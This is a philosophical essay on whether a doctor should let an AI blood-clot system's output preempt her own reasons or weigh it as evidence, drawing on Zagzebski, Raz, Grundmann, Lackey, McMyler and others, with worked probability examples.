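Suppose a doctor has good evidence that an AI system estimates the risk of a blood clot better than she does. She has also examined the patient herself. She has felt his calf, measured his heart rate and heard how the breathlessness began. Philosophers disagree about how she should use these findings once she has the system's answer. On the preemption view, which Zagzebski holds, the answer replaces her own reasons. On the total evidence view, the answer is strong evidence that she should weigh with everything else she knows.

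The disagreement matters for autonomy. A doctor who weighs the system's answer along with her other evidence is still judging the case herself. If she lets the answer replace her reasons, she has handed that judgement over to the system, much as someone who obeys an order hands it over to whoever gave the order.

### The track-record argument

The main argument for preemption, from Raz, is that a person who sometimes overrules a better judge is right less often than one who always follows that judge. Keren's *Zagzebski on Authority and Preemption in the Domain of Belief* restates it with Raz's example of an investor who has to decide whether to sell some shares and whose adviser makes the right choice more often than he does. Zagzebski thinks the argument works equally well for belief.

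Suppose the ward doctor and the system each say whether a patient has a clot, and half the patients have one. The doctor is right for 70% of patients and the system for 90%, whether or not they have a clot. Their errors are independent, so the system is wrong equally often for patients the doctor gets right and for those she gets wrong. Out of 100 patients, both are right for 63, only the system is right for 27, only the doctor is right for 7, and both are wrong for 3.

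The argument holds so far, because she is right about 90 patients if she always takes the system's answer but only 80 if she sides with herself in half of the 34 disagreements.

But a doctor who knew these figures would not side with herself in half the disagreements, because when she and the system disagree, the system is right with probability 0.27/0.34, or about 79%. If she gives her own judgement its proper weight, the system's answer will outweigh it every time, so she too will be right about 90 patients. The track-record argument therefore shows that deferring to the system is better than weighing the evidence badly, but not that it is better than weighing it well.

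The two views lead to different levels of confidence. When the doctor and the system agree, their answer is right in 63 cases out of 66, or about 95% of the time. The doctor who weighs her evidence is therefore 95% confident when they agree and 79% confident in the system's answer when they disagree, while the doctor who preempts is 90% confident in every case. Both doctors' confidence matches their accuracy on average, but only the first can tell the safer answers from the riskier ones. A common measure of accuracy is the average squared gap between a probability and the truth, where lower is better. The first doctor scores 0.084 and the second 0.090.

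### Suspending judgement

That difference can change what the doctor should believe. Keren points out that an investor who makes no decision has in effect kept his shares, whereas someone wondering whether a claim is true can suspend judgement instead of believing the claim or its opposite. If she suspends judgement in some of the cases where she and the expert disagree, she can have a lower rate of false beliefs than the expert, because the expert is most likely to be wrong in those cases.

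How often she should do this depends on how bad a false belief is compared with missing a true one. If a true belief scores +1, a false belief −*k* and suspended judgement 0, then believing an answer that has probability *p* of being right has an expected score of *p* − (1 − *p*)*k*. This is positive only when *k* is below *p*/(1 − *p*). In a disagreement, the doctor who weighs everything has *p* = 27/34, so she should believe the system only if *k* is below about 3.9. The doctor who preempts keeps the 90% figure, so she believes the system up to *k* = 9.

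If *k* is 5, the preempting doctor believes all 100 answers and scores 90 − 50 = 40. The other doctor believes only the 66 answers that match her own and scores 63 − 15 = 48. If *k* is 12, the preempting doctor finds 90% accuracy too risky, suspends judgement about every patient and scores 0. The other doctor still believes the 66 shared answers and scores 27. Preemption makes a person trust answers too much when she has grounds to doubt them and too little when her own judgement confirms them.

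There is no such gap when someone must choose between two acts and the stakes are equal. The patient either gets the drug or doesn't, and 79% and 90% are both above half, so both doctors follow the system. Keren notes that Raz's argument needs an assumption of this kind about the stakes. Suppose that missing a clot is five times as bad as giving the drug needlessly, so treatment is the better choice whenever the chance of a clot is above one in six. The system answers "no clot" and the doctor thinks there is one. If she preempts, she puts the chance of a clot at 10% and does not treat, but if she also weighs her own judgement, she puts it at 21% and treats.

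The third option, leaving the question open, also creates a difficulty for Zagzebski's truth thesis, on which a person is justified in believing an authority if doing so makes her more likely to be right than working the matter out herself. Keren imagines Al, who knows that he will very probably get a question wrong on his own, and that deferring to Sue, a second-year student, would make this only slightly less likely. Deferring to Sue is Al's most reliable method, but it doesn't justify him in believing what she believes. Someone with access only to a poor chatbot may be in the same position, and she can leave the question open instead of believing the chatbot.

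Zagzebski grants that there are three options and replies that the authority has them too. An authority who finds the evidence inconclusive can say "withhold judgement". A follower who believes or withholds as the authority says will again have the better record. She adds that people who care more about avoiding false beliefs than about gaining true ones may reasonably withhold more often.

For an AI, this reply works only if the system declines to answer when it doesn't know. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, uses a test of factual knowledge called AA-Omniscience to measure how often a model guesses on questions it cannot answer correctly. In its tests of October and November 2026, some leading models guessed often and others rarely.

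Two models could each answer 80 questions in 100 correctly and differ only in how they handle the other 20. If the first guesses wrong on 12 of them and declines the rest, 87% of the answers it gives are right. If the second guesses wrong on only one and declines the rest, 99% of its answers are right. When *k* is 9, a user who believes every answer and withholds judgment whenever the model declines scores 71 with the second model but −28 with the first, which is worse than believing nothing.

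Zagzebski's reply therefore works well for some models and poorly for others. Even with the more careful model, the doctor's own view still counts a little. If she is right 70% of the time, independently of the model, and she disagrees with one of its answers, the chance that the answer is right falls from 99% to about 97%, a drop she can ignore for most purposes. With the model that guesses freely, the chance falls from 87% to 74%. Neither model has information about how bad a false belief would be for her unless she provides it, so either may answer when she would prefer it to decline.

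Keren rejects the track-record argument but still accepts preemption, because he thinks it is part of trust. In his view, a hearer who keeps weighing all the evidence just in case doesn't trust the speaker, just as parents who install cameras throughout the house as a precaution don't trust the babysitter. Jäger (2022), in *Epistemic Authority*, a handbook chapter on the debate, replies that trust comes in degrees, and that a person can be less vigilant without giving up vigilance altogether. Keren's argument is weaker still for AI, because it relies on the idea that a speaker who says "trust me" can fairly complain if the hearer keeps checking, whereas a doctor who double-checks a clot system doesn't wrong anyone.

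### Shared evidence and shared errors

Jan Constantin and Thomas Grundmann defend preemption differently, by comparing an authority's word to an undercutting defeater, which is a reason to think that some evidence does not support a belief. In *Preemptive Authority*, Grundmann gives the example of a man who sees widgets that look red and then learns that a red light is shining on them. Their appearance is no longer evidence that they are red, even if he looks again.

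Hexsel, in *Epistemic Authorities, Preemption and Predatory Behavior*, reconstructs their argument. Applied to the doctor and the clot system, it runs roughly as follows:

1. Suppose the doctor may give her own medical evidence some weight after she learns the system's estimate.
2. Then her final estimate will differ from the system's, if only slightly.
3. She has reason to think that the system has better evidence than she does and evaluates it better.
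4. So she has reason to think that its estimate is more accurate than hers.
5. It would be irrational to adopt the less accurate estimate, so she may give her own evidence no weight.

The philosopher Jennifer Lackey objected to the second step. She argued that a person could give some weight to her own evidence but so much more to the authority's word that she ends up agreeing with the authority anyway. Hexsel answers that this works for plain belief but not for degrees of confidence, because any weight the person gives her own evidence should change how confident she is.

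The fourth step seems weaker. The third step gives the doctor reason to think the system's estimate is better than the one she would reach *alone*. But she is considering an estimate that combines the two, which can be more accurate than either. In the worked example, the combined estimate is the most accurate of the three, even though the system is much better than the doctor.

Grundmann's restrictions partly answer this point. The argument applies only if the layperson has no reason to think that she holds relevant evidence the expert lacks, that the expert is relying on reasons from outside the field, or that the evidence allows several equally rational answers. Even if the system had all the doctor's evidence, her disagreement would be informative unless she tended to go wrong where the system did. Two people who add up the same column of figures can make different mistakes, and if their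 totals differ, at least one of them has made one.

The worked example changes if the doctor and the system make some of the same errors. The table keeps the doctor's accuracy at 70% and the system's at 90%, and varies how many of the system's errors she shares.

| Of every 10 errors the system makes, the doctor shares | System right when they agree | System right when they disagree | In a disagreement, believe the system if *k* is below |
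|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (independent errors) | 95% | 79% | 3.9 |
| 5 | 93% | 83% | 5 |
| 7.5 | 90% | 90% | 9 |
| 10 | 88% | 100% | any value |

When the doctor shares three quarters of the system's errors, preemption is exactly right, because her opinion carries no information once she knows the system's. When she shares them all, her disagreement is evidence that the system is right, since she never disagrees with it when it is wrong. Their errors may overlap because a blurred scan misleads them both, or because the system learned from scans labelled by doctors with the same training as hers. A second chatbot that learned from much the same text as the first may also repeat its mistakes, which would make their agreement weaker evidence than it appears. These results fit the conclusion of Lackey's paper *To Preempt or Not to Preempt* that people should not adopt a general policy of either adding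 an authority's reasons to their own or replacing their own with them.

Grundmann himself readmits some of this evidence by allowing laypeople to consider who agrees with an expert, even when the others are laypeople too. He says that if 1,000 people who are slightly better than chance at mental arithmetic independently reach the same answer, their agreement outweighs an expert who is right 90% of the time. If just three doctors with the 70% record independently agreed on an answer that differed from the system's, the system would be more likely wrong than right. If two colleagues' opinions count as evidence, it is hard to see why the third doctor must leave out her own merely because it is hers.

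### Reasons for the answer the authority gives

Suppose the doctor already believes the patient has a clot because his calf is swollen and his heart is racing, and the system then gives the same answer. Under preemption, she should still replace her reasons with the system's answer. Jäger thinks preemption is wrong about such cases, which are central to his earlier paper *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2015).

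Jäger also reports a probabilistic version of the objection, from the philosopher Katherine Dormandy. Let *a* be the fact that an authority believes a claim, and let *r* be another reason for the claim. Suppose the two are consistent, neither follows from the other, and neither makes the other less likely. Dormandy argues that the claim is then more probable for someone who has both *a* and *r* than for someone whose only relevant reason is *a*. A person who has both but believes the claim only because of *a* uses less of her evidence than she could.

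This objection is about *basing* a belief on a reason, which means holding the belief because of that reason and takes more than having the reason available. Jäger and Dormandy complain that preemption requires people to detach a belief from good reasons on which they had properly based it. Suppose a doctor lets the system's claim replace her own reasons, and it turns out that the system read another patient's scan. Her belief has then lost its only support. She may go back to the observations in her notes, but a doctor who had kept using them would not need to.

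Defenders of preemption answer that the doctor would be counting the same evidence twice, since the authority has probably already considered her reasons. Jäger replies that "the authority believes this partly because of *r*" is a different reason from *r* itself, so it is unclear why the two can't support a belief together. Double counting is a legitimate worry when the evidence overlaps. If the system measured the swelling in the same calf, the doctor's noticing it adds little, but if the system was given only the chest scan, her observation is new evidence and leaving it out would be a mistake.

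Grundmann also replies that even when a layperson agrees with the expert, she may have reached the right answer by luck or bad reasoning, so it is safer for her to rely on the expert. That is a good reason not to rely on her own reasoning instead of the expert's, but it doesn't show that she should give up the extra support of relying on both when her record is better than chance and her errors are independent of the expert's.

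Jäger's other objection is that good teachers usually want pupils to understand where their reasoning went wrong and how much weight each consideration deserves, rather than drop their own reasons and adopt the teacher's view. He calls such people Socratic authorities because, like Socrates, they may advance someone's understanding without supplying the answer. Grundmann agrees that laypeople want understanding but thinks they should believe the expert first. The learner then practises working towards the answer she already accepts. Once she regularly reaches the same conclusions as the expert, she has become an expert and can rely on her own reasoning.

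### Bad authorities and absurd claims

Lackey (2018) argues in *Experts and Peer Disagreement* that it is better to treat experts as advisers than as authorities. One of her objections to preemption is that it can trap people in bad communities. Someone raised among white supremacists will choose authorities from among them, and may do so conscientiously. Once the authorities' word has replaced his own reasons, he seems to have no grounds left for rejecting it.

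A single absurd claim from a good source raises the same problem. In Zagzebski's example, a trusted physician tells a patient to take 4,000 pills an hour for the rest of her life. Zagzebski thinks the absurdity of the advice can lead the patient to stop treating the physician as an authority. Grundmann also defends preemption, but he thinks this reply fails. If the physician's word has replaced the patient's medical reasons, she can't use those reasons to dismiss the physician.

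Grundmann proposes that an expert's word replaces only your reasons from the expert's own field. The patient may still use logic, knowledge from other subjects, and facts about what other experts think. For example, she can reason that she would have heard of it if doctors ever prescribed pills on that scale. If a calculator displays 2 + 2 = 5, she can reject the result because she knows that mathematicians agree on 4. Grundmann also warns that the apparent absurdity of a claim is only weak evidence that it is false. In the Monty Hall puzzle, a game-show contestant picks one of three doors, and the host then opens another that has no prize behind it. Switching to the remaining door raises the chance of winning from one third to two thirds, yet in studies about 85% of people don't switch. A capable AI will sometimes give users true answers that look just as wrong.

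The limit helps only people who can consult other sources. Grundmann accepts that in a community cut off from outside opinion, members may be rationally required to accept their pastor's false claim that women are morally inferior to men. Jäger points out that such a pastor was never an authority if an authority must really be in a better position to know. But he concedes that this doesn't help people who can't tell whether their pastor is in that position. Lange thinks AI makes the problem worse, because algorithms can shape what users see and believe in ways they don't notice.

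In *Preemption and the Problem of the Predatory Expert*, Lackey later raised the case of experts who abuse their position. One of her examples, as Hexsel describes it, is a gynaecologist who used his medical expertise to assault patients. Suppose he tells a patient that what he is doing is standard practice. If his word replaces her reasons for thinking otherwise, preemption seems to require her to believe him. Hexsel replies that only an authority's actual opinion replaces a layperson's reasons, and this man is lying about his. Once the patient sees what he is doing, she also has good grounds to doubt that he believes what he says.

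This reply is difficult to apply to AI. A user has only the output, and if the system has no beliefs, there is no sincere opinion to contrast with it. She would need to know whether something other than accuracy shaped the answer, such as a company tuning its chatbot to recommend its own products. She is unlikely to learn that from the answer.

### Lange's rule for AI

Lange considers a version of preemption for AI, on which the output of a recognised artificial authority replaces the user's own reasons. He sees why it appeals, but he thinks the success of AI systems encourages people to regard them as infallible, and to assume that a system has already taken their own reasons into account. He proposes that the output should be a "contributory" reason, which the user combines with her others. His rule is that she should defer by default but withhold or reconsider deference under any of four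 conditions:

1. The question falls outside the domain in which someone has validated the system. The patient is pregnant, say, and the trials included no pregnant women.
2. There is evidence that the system is biased or keeps making the same error. An audit may have found that it misses clots in patients who have just had surgery.
3. A comparably reliable authority, human or artificial, disagrees. If two systems that are each right 90% of the time give opposite answers, and their errors are independent, the doctor's confidence in either should fall to 50%.
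4. The user has reasons of her own that the system plausibly did not consider. The patient may have told her about a long flight that nobody entered in his record.

Lange suggests that in the last case the user can either give the system the new information and ask for an updated assessment, or weigh her reasons against its conclusion herself. He also thinks the rule gives a reason for human oversight that doesn't depend on moral or political values, because someone has to notice when one of the conditions holds.

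Lange presents this as a total evidence view, but in practice the rule is close to Grundmann's version of preemption. Both make exceptions for questions outside the authority's field, for disagreement among experts and for evidence the authority lacks. If the doctor studies the same scan as the system and disagrees, none of Lange's conditions applies, because she is not a comparably reliable authority and has no new evidence. Under the rule she should then defer, although her confidence should be 79% in the worked example and suspending judgement may be better. To get the full benefit of weighing evidence, she would need a fifth condition for cases where her independent judgement disagrees with the system and a false belief would be harmful.

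The two views differ more over the second condition. On Lange's view, a doctor can use her medical knowledge to recognise that the system keeps making the same mistake. On Grundmann's view, the system's answers have replaced that knowledge on the questions they settle, so she would need evidence from elsewhere, such as an audit or other experts.

The fourth condition addresses a problem that also arises with human authorities. Jäger tells a story from the philosopher Bocheński, who as a trainee pilot carefully planned a flight at 9,500 feet. His instructor called the plan nonsense, told him to fly at 5,500 feet by another route, and took off without explaining. Bocheński followed him, not knowing whether the instructor had considered the reasons behind his plan. A doctor who gets only a number from a clot system is in a similar position, except that she can often find out which data the system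 received.

Constantin and Grundmann say that an authority loses its special standing on any question the layperson can settle at least as well. For example, if an astronomer predicts that a comet will be visible tonight, anyone with good eyesight can go outside and check. Jäger objects that the astronomer would then lose authority even when the layperson sees the comet, which seems odd because the prediction was correct. The total evidence view avoids this problem because the observation and the prediction can support each other.

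### When the user misjudges reliability

All these calculations assume that the doctor knows how reliable she and the system are. Suppose she is right 70% of the time but believes she is right 95% of the time. She will calculate that she is more likely than the system to be right when they disagree, so she will side with herself every time and be right about 70 patients instead of 90. Any estimate of her own accuracy above 90% has the same effect. A doctor who preempts avoids this mistake, because she doesn't consult her estimate of her own accuracy once she has accepted that the system is more reliable.

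Overconfidence of this kind is common. Grundmann cites work by the psychologists Kruger and Dunning suggesting that people with little competence in a subject tend to believe they are competent. This overconfidence also counts against a policy Lackey has suggested, of following the authority unless one is sure it is wrong. Hexsel, drawing on Grundmann, points out that laypeople are quite often certain of things that are false, and that their certainty may come from knowing too little about the subject to see its difficulty.

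Preemption may be best defended as a practical rule for people who can't judge their own reliability. The total evidence view better describes what the evidence supports, but someone who applies it while badly overestimating her own reliability will do worse than someone who simply defers. A tenant with no record of being right about the law has little basis for deciding how much her own view of her lease should count against a well-tested legal AI, while a radiologist who has seen follow-up results on thousands of her own readings has a much better basis for weighing her judgment.

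Overrating the system is a different danger. If the doctor believes it is right 90% of the time when it is really right 70% of the time, preemption leaves her right 70% of the time but 90% confident. Weighing both opinions gives her no better answers, since she still sides with the system, but it can help her discover the problem. If her accuracy estimates are correct and the errors are independent, she should disagree with the system about 34 patients in 100. If the system's true accuracy is 70%, she will disagree with it about 42. She could notice the difference over several hundred patients, provided she writes down her own answer before seeing the system's. But she would also see 42 disagreements if the system were as accurate as she thought and she herself were right only 60% of the time. To find out which estimate was wrong, she would have to follow up the patients and see who had clots.

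## The argument that belief and obedience raise the same problem

A simple argument suggests that belief escapes the paradox of authority. Suppose the ward doctor puts the chance of a clot at 5%, reads the system's estimate of 20% and moves to 15%. She has used the system's claim as evidence about the patient, as she would use a blood test. Accepting a conflicting claim was supposed to mean going against her own judgement of the reasons, but new evidence changes what those reasons support. She seems to have surrendered nothing, because she is still following her reasons when she moves to 15%. Obeying an order means acting on it whatever she judges, so on this view the paradox is a problem only for obedience.

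McMyler's *Theoretical Anarchism* (2014) gives reason to think this comparison is unfair. The comparison treats the claim as evidence and the directive as a demand for obedience, but people can treat either one either way.

### Orders, testimony and private judgement

McMyler starts from Wolff's philosophical anarchism but leaves out its moral premise that people have a duty to be autonomous, which many philosophers reject. Following the legal philosopher Scott Shapiro, McMyler argues that the anarchist doesn't need this premise, because the position is about reasons. Someone who gives an order means to create what McMyler calls a "distinctively authoritative" reason, which requires the hearer to suspend her private judgement about what to do in favour of the authority's. The anarchist holds that no such reason can exist, because a person who truly suspended her judgement would no longer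 be responding to reasons and so could not be acting for one.

McMyler imagines ordering someone to hand over her wallet when he has no authority over her. She might decide that he needs the money and give it to him. She might even take his order as a reliable sign that he needs it. In both cases she has made up her own mind, so she has conformed to the order without obeying it.

The anarchist can therefore admit that an order gives people something to take into account, as a child's scream gives an adult reason to run and help. McMyler uses this point to defend Wolff's example of the passenger on the sinking ship. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt thought the example contradicted Wolff's remark that an autonomous person may do what she is told but not because she was told. McMyler answers that the passenger never suspends her judgement.

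McMyler's example for belief is a respected climate scientist who tells him that the planet is warming, largely because of human activity, although his own experience suggests that temperatures are falling. She means him to rely on her judgement in place of his own, and she doesn't lay out the data for him to draw his own conclusion. If he adds her statement to his other evidence and works out what to think, he may come to believe what she says, but he will not have believed *her*. McMyler takes this distinction from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe.

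A "theoretical anarchist" denies that anyone's word can give a reason for belief that requires the hearer to suspend her judgement, but can still regard the scientist's word as excellent evidence. McMyler thinks most epistemologists hold this position without stating it. Some of them regard testimony as ordinary inductive evidence, worth as much as the speaker's record suggests. Others think people may believe what they hear without checking any record, much as they believe their eyes. Neither group asks the hearer to suspend her judgement, and most of them find the idea absurd. Most political philosophers, however, think genuine orders are possible. McMyler finds no good reason for this difference, since one could just as well ask how an order could be more than a fairly reliable guide to what to do.

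William Godwin, whom McMyler describes as possibly the first modern philosophical anarchist, treated belief and obedience alike. He held that nobody knows that the angles of a triangle add up to two right angles merely because Euclid said so, and that each person has to understand the proof. He also held that people should act only on their own judgment of an action's merits. Few people now accept his standard for knowledge, which would mean that most people know very little science. The theoretical anarchist doesn't need that standard, because she can say that good evidence of Euclid's reliability is enough for knowledge.

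### Using a directive as evidence

The clot system shows more exactly than the wallet example how a directive can serve as evidence. Suppose the hospital has found that the system displays "start the drug" for 90% of patients who have a clot and 10% of those who don't. The directive is then nine times as likely to appear if there is a clot as if there isn't. The doctor thought the chance of a clot was 5%, or odds of 1 to 19. Multiplying by nine gives odds of 9 to 19, or a chance of about 32%. If a missed clot is again five times as bad as needless treatment, she should treat whenever the chance is above one in six, so she should now give the drug.

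The directive reversed her decision, but she used her own judgement throughout. If she had initially put the chance at 1%, the same directive would have raised her estimate only to about 8%, and she should have withheld the drug. If the directive had had authority over her, she would have been bound to follow it in both cases.

There are therefore four ways for her to take what appears on the screen:

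| | Taken as evidence | Taken as a preemptive reason |
|---|---|---|
| **Belief:** "there is a 20% chance of a clot" | She adjusts her own estimate. No paradox. | She adopts 20% in place of her own estimate. The paradox arises. |
| **Action:** "start the drug" | She raises her estimate and decides whether to treat. No paradox. | She starts the drug in place of deciding. The paradox arises. |

The paradox arises when an AI's output replaces a person's own judgement, whether the output is a claim or a directive. McMyler concludes that, unless someone finds a relevant difference between the two cases, we should either accept both authority over belief and authority over action or reject both. People who think testimony can only ever be evidence should be ready to say the same about orders, and those who think there are genuine orders should be ready to accept genuine authority over belief.

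McMyler rejects both kinds of anarchism, partly because they would make the ordinary practice of giving orders incoherent, but he doesn't try to refute them here. His conclusion is conditional, and it would fail if one of the differences Anscombe proposed between the two kinds of authority affected the suspension of judgement.

If the conditional holds, the doctor escapes the paradox by using whatever her AI system produces as evidence. Getting claims from it instead of directives isn't enough. The system then has no authority in the strict sense. She gives its output as much weight as its record supports and treats it, in McMyler's comparison, like the output of an impersonal instrument.

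That would be a serious loss in dealing with people. A scientist who says "I'm telling you, this is happening" wants the hearer to believe her, and she might reasonably feel slighted if he merely noted her statement and adjusted his estimate. The loss seems much smaller with a machine that has vouched for nothing. Someone could consistently accept both kinds of anarchism about machines but not about people.

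Using an output as evidence is also difficult in practice, because it takes knowledge that many users don't have. The doctor could calculate her 32% only because the hospital had measured how often the directive appears with and without a clot. Lange observes that replacing one's own reasons with an AI's answer is most attractive for laypeople who have no view of the matter or whose reasons conflict. They are also likely to be the least able to judge how much weight the answer deserves. But someone with no view has little private judgement to suspend, so she may lose less by simply accepting the answer.

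### Can anyone set a reason aside?

The argument so far assumes that people can take an output as a preemptive reason. Dougherty (2014), in *Zagzebski, Authority, and Faith*, doubts that they can. Zagzebski says that a person who believes on authority doesn't ignore the reasons she sets aside. Dougherty finds this mysterious and asks how anyone can look a reason "square in the face" and remain unmoved.

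He proposes weighing instead. Suppose he is 90% confident of something, while Maria, an expert whose opinion should count twice as much as his, is 80% confident. He takes the weighted average, (0.8 + 0.8 + 0.9)/3, or about 83%. If her opinion should count for only 10% more than his, the result is about 85%. The method works for any difference in expertise, whereas preemption needs a threshold at which a person stops weighing the expert's opinion against their own and simply adopts it. Dougherty sees no reason for such a threshold. Weighing can also give nearly the same result as preemption. If the ward doctor gave the system's 20% nine times the weight of her own 5%, she would arrive at 18.5%.

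Dougherty allows two cases that look like preemption. In one, a person learns for certain that she has no idea what she is doing, so she should give her own reasoning no weight. He thinks this case is only theoretical, because nobody should be that certain of anything. In the other, which is common, a person learns before looking into a question that somebody else is so much better placed that her own inquiry would be a waste of time. She leaves the question to them and has no reasoning of her own to set aside. Dougherty suspects that preemption gets its appeal from such cases, which he classes as practical decisions about how to use one's time. Many uses of AI fit this description well. A doctor who reads the system's estimate before thinking about the patient, and then moves on to the next bed, has decided not to investigate, which is different from examining her own evidence and refusing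 to be moved by it.

Zagzebski replies with a dilemma. If obeying requires preemption and preemption is impossible, then nobody can obey anyone. If obeying doesn't require preemption, and a directive is just one more piece of evidence, then obedience is just doing what a rational person would do anyway. Her reply relies on the same link between belief and action that McMyler defends. It doesn't show that preemption is possible, and she agrees that the psychology of preemption needs closer study. Dougherty could accept much of the dilemma, since he is inclined to think that nobody, including God, has authority over moral agents who haven't granted it. But he also says that at his confirmation he vowed to obey the Church, and that the vow gave the Church a kind of authority over him. If he can do more to keep that vow than weigh the Church's word as evidence, he needs to explain how.

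McMyler raises a separate doubt, about belief only, that could undermine his own parallel. Raz's exclusionary reasons are reasons against acting on a consideration, and acting on a consideration is something people do. But a reason for belief has to bear on whether something is true. Evidence about whether the patient has a clot doesn't answer whether the doctor should base her estimate on the swollen calf. Raz's kind of preemption might therefore exist for action but not for belief.

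McMyler keeps the parallel by arguing that an authority takes over responsibility from the hearer, but this helps little with an AI system if the system can't take responsibility for anything. Grundmann's comparison with widgets under a red light suggests another way to understand preemption in belief. The doctor might learn that her own findings add nothing once she has the system's estimate. If she sets them aside for that reason, she is using her own judgement to respond to evidence, so preemption of this sort raises no paradox.

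Something similar may be true of action. Raz imagines Ann, who has until midnight to accept a complicated investment and is too tired and upset to trust her own judgement. She turns it down without deciding whether it is a good investment, and Raz says she has an exclusionary reason, a reason not to act on the merits. Himma's *The Practical Otiosity of Exclusionary Reasons* (2024) argues that it is just as coherent to describe her as weighing ordinary reasons, such as a tired person's reason to avoid commitments she may have misunderstood. In Himma's view, ordinary reasons can always play whatever role an exclusionary reason would play in deliberation. He also cites Daniel Whiting, who rejects exclusionary reasons altogether, arguing that people can't choose which reasons to act for.

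These objections weaken the idea of preemption, but they apply to belief and obedience in much the same way. If nobody ever really sets a reason aside, then the doctor keeps her judgement both when she believes the system and when she obeys it, and she has no authority above her in either case.

### Habits of obedience and habits of belief

Quigley proposes a way of following authority without weighing each directive or excluding reasons. He imagines a government that reasonably closes the borders between districts during a pandemic. One citizen has a sick relative a few streets away, across a closed border, who can't get proper care. She is no expert on pandemics, but she can see that nobody drew the border with her relative in mind. Quigley thinks she should at least deliberate about crossing it, which an exclusionary reason would forbid.

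Quigley's alternative is a habit of obedience, by which he means a disposition that people can train and that works automatically until something unusual interrupts it. He borrows the example of a cowboy who rides beside a herd on a familiar path and steers only when something spooks the cattle. A habit prevents deliberation from starting, whereas an exclusionary reason removes some considerations from a deliberation that is already going on. Once something interrupts the habit, every reason counts again.

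Quigley argues that such habits do better than exclusion by Raz's own standard, which is how well they help people do what they have reason to do. He leaves open whether following such a habit still counts as obeying an authority. Wolff would probably say it doesn't, since the person acts from routine and may not be thinking of the authority's right to command.

A doctor could have a similar habit of belief. After later scans have confirmed hundreds of the system's estimates, she believes its figure without making her own. One day it shows 2% for a man with a swollen calf and a racing heart. She stops and weighs the calf, the heart rate and the system's record. The habit doesn't fit either column of the table, because while she follows it she is neither weighing evidence nor setting aside a judgement, having formed none. When she does form one, she follows it instead of the habit, so the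 conflict that the paradox depends on never quite occurs. Wolff could still complain that she hasn't taken responsibility for her belief about each patient. But she can take responsibility for the habit by checking the system's record and staying ready to interrupt the habit.

How much this helps depends on whether the system is more likely to be wrong in the cases that look odd to her. Suppose the system is right for 90 patients in 100, and 12 cases look odd to her, including 6 of its 10 errors. If she reconsiders those 12 and gets 9 right, the total rises from 90 to 93. But if oddness is unrelated to error, the system will be right in about 11 of the 12. Getting 9 right would then lower the total to about 88, and she would do better not to reconsider them.

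A habit of believing an AI seems riskier than the cowboy's in this respect, because a wrong estimate looks just like a correct one, whereas a bolting herd is hard to miss. The doctor notices that 2% is odd only because she has examined the man's calf, and a tenant asking a chatbot about her lease may have no comparable evidence. Quigley himself warns that habits can become too entrenched, and he describes how good government strengthens obedience by giving citizens less cause to interrupt the habit. An accurate AI would presumably strengthen a habit of belief in the same way, and a user who has had no cause to interrupt it for months may be slow to notice when she should.

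### Whether an AI can only advise

Some readers will think the action row of the table needs correcting for AI, because a machine has no standing to command anyone. Owens defines a command as communicating the intention to put someone under an obligation by that very communication. By contrast, a patient may be obliged to follow his doctor's advice, perhaps because he promised his insurance company that he would, but the obligation doesn't come from her declaring it. She can't order him to follow it unless they are both in the army. Owens adds that obeying a command transfers responsibility, so a soldier who confiscates a car on orders can refer complaints to his officer.

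On this definition, "start the drug" is only advice in the imperative mood, unless the hospital requires doctors to follow it, in which case the hospital is giving the command. The philosopher Stephen Darwall's account of authority supports the same conclusion. *Three Conceptions of Practical Authority* (Star and Delmas, 2011) explains that, on his account, practical authority over people includes the standing to hold them accountable. If someone is standing on your foot, you may demand that he move and blame him if he refuses. A clot system can record that a doctor ignored it, but it is hard to see what would entitle it to blame her.

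Star and Delmas prefer a thinner conception, on which practical authority is normative authority that concerns action. They hold that there are preemptive reasons for belief as well as for action. Under that conception, lacking the standing to blame people wouldn't by itself disqualify an AI system. The conception also fits McMyler's parallel better than Darwall's account does, since Darwall denies that authority over belief has this interpersonal character.

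Even if an AI only advises, the doctor may still let it decide for her. McMyler describes an adviser as presenting considerations that the hearer can assess for herself. That fits a system that displays "I would treat" along with its reasons. Owens points out that people often follow expert advice when they can't assess the reasons, and he quotes Raz's remark that someone who does this is excluding the conflicting reasons he knows about. A doctor who follows "I would treat" at four in the morning without seeing any reasons may be in that position. If so, the system's judgement has replaced hers as fully as if she had obeyed an order.

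The ward doctor may also think the AI system has given her an order. *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (2025) leaves open whether an AI system could have authority over a person, since authority may require a capacity for moral responsibility, and treats separately whether people will believe, or act as if, a system has authority over them. If the doctor starts the drug because she thinks the system is entitled to tell her to, she suspends her judgement as a soldier does when following an order. But the soldier's officer can be held responsible for the order, whereas the doctor can't tell the patient's family to hold the system responsible if he bleeds.

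## Where believing differs from obeying

If McMyler's parallel is right, the doctor who believes the clot system gives up as much of her own judgement as she would by obeying it. But the parallel fails if belief and action differ in a way that matters to the paradox. Philosophers have proposed several differences, and some are real but don't help her. A difference helps only if it explains how she can replace her own estimate of 5% with the system's 20% and still keep the judgement an autonomous person is supposed to keep.

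### Learning from mathematicians and from explorers

Wolff seems to object less to belief than to obedience. He says that an autonomous person may learn about her moral obligations from others, but only as one mathematician learns from another, by hearing arguments and recognising that they are valid. She may not take claims about her obligations on trust, as people take an explorer's reports of places they can't go and see. This restriction covers only obligations. Wolff finds no fault with believing an explorer about where a river runs, and the chance of a clot is much more like the course of a river than like a duty.

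Other philosophers, known as pessimists about moral testimony, explicitly say that people may take factual beliefs from others but should not take moral ones. *Anscombe, Anarchism, and Authority*, a paper forthcoming in the journal *Ergo*, quotes the pessimist Robert Howell, who says we can "push off the work of knowing and discovering non-normative facts" to experts but not the work of discovering moral facts. Howell's reason is that people's moral beliefs, and the actions based on them, should express their own character. Another pessimist, Alison Hills, describes Eleanor, who believes that eating meat is wrong simply because a friend says so. Eleanor may be right, but she doesn't understand why, so she may get a similar question wrong.

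On this view, the doctor may rely on the system for the 20% figure, but she should not rely on it for the belief that she ought to treat. However, Wolff counts gaining knowledge and predicting outcomes among the burdens of taking responsibility for an action. The doctor predicts an outcome when she judges whether the drug will help this patient or make him bleed. If she has to make every such prediction herself, she neglects part of her responsibility when she believes the system, even about a fact.

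That would be an impossible standard, because a doctor would have to repeat a drug's trials before she could responsibly prescribe it. Gaining knowledge more plausibly includes getting it from someone who has it, such as an explorer who has seen the river. Wolff says only that a responsible person does not neglect the duty of trying to find out what is right. The doctor can meet that duty by checking that someone has tested the system on patients like hers, but she neglects it if she copies a figure from an untested chatbot.

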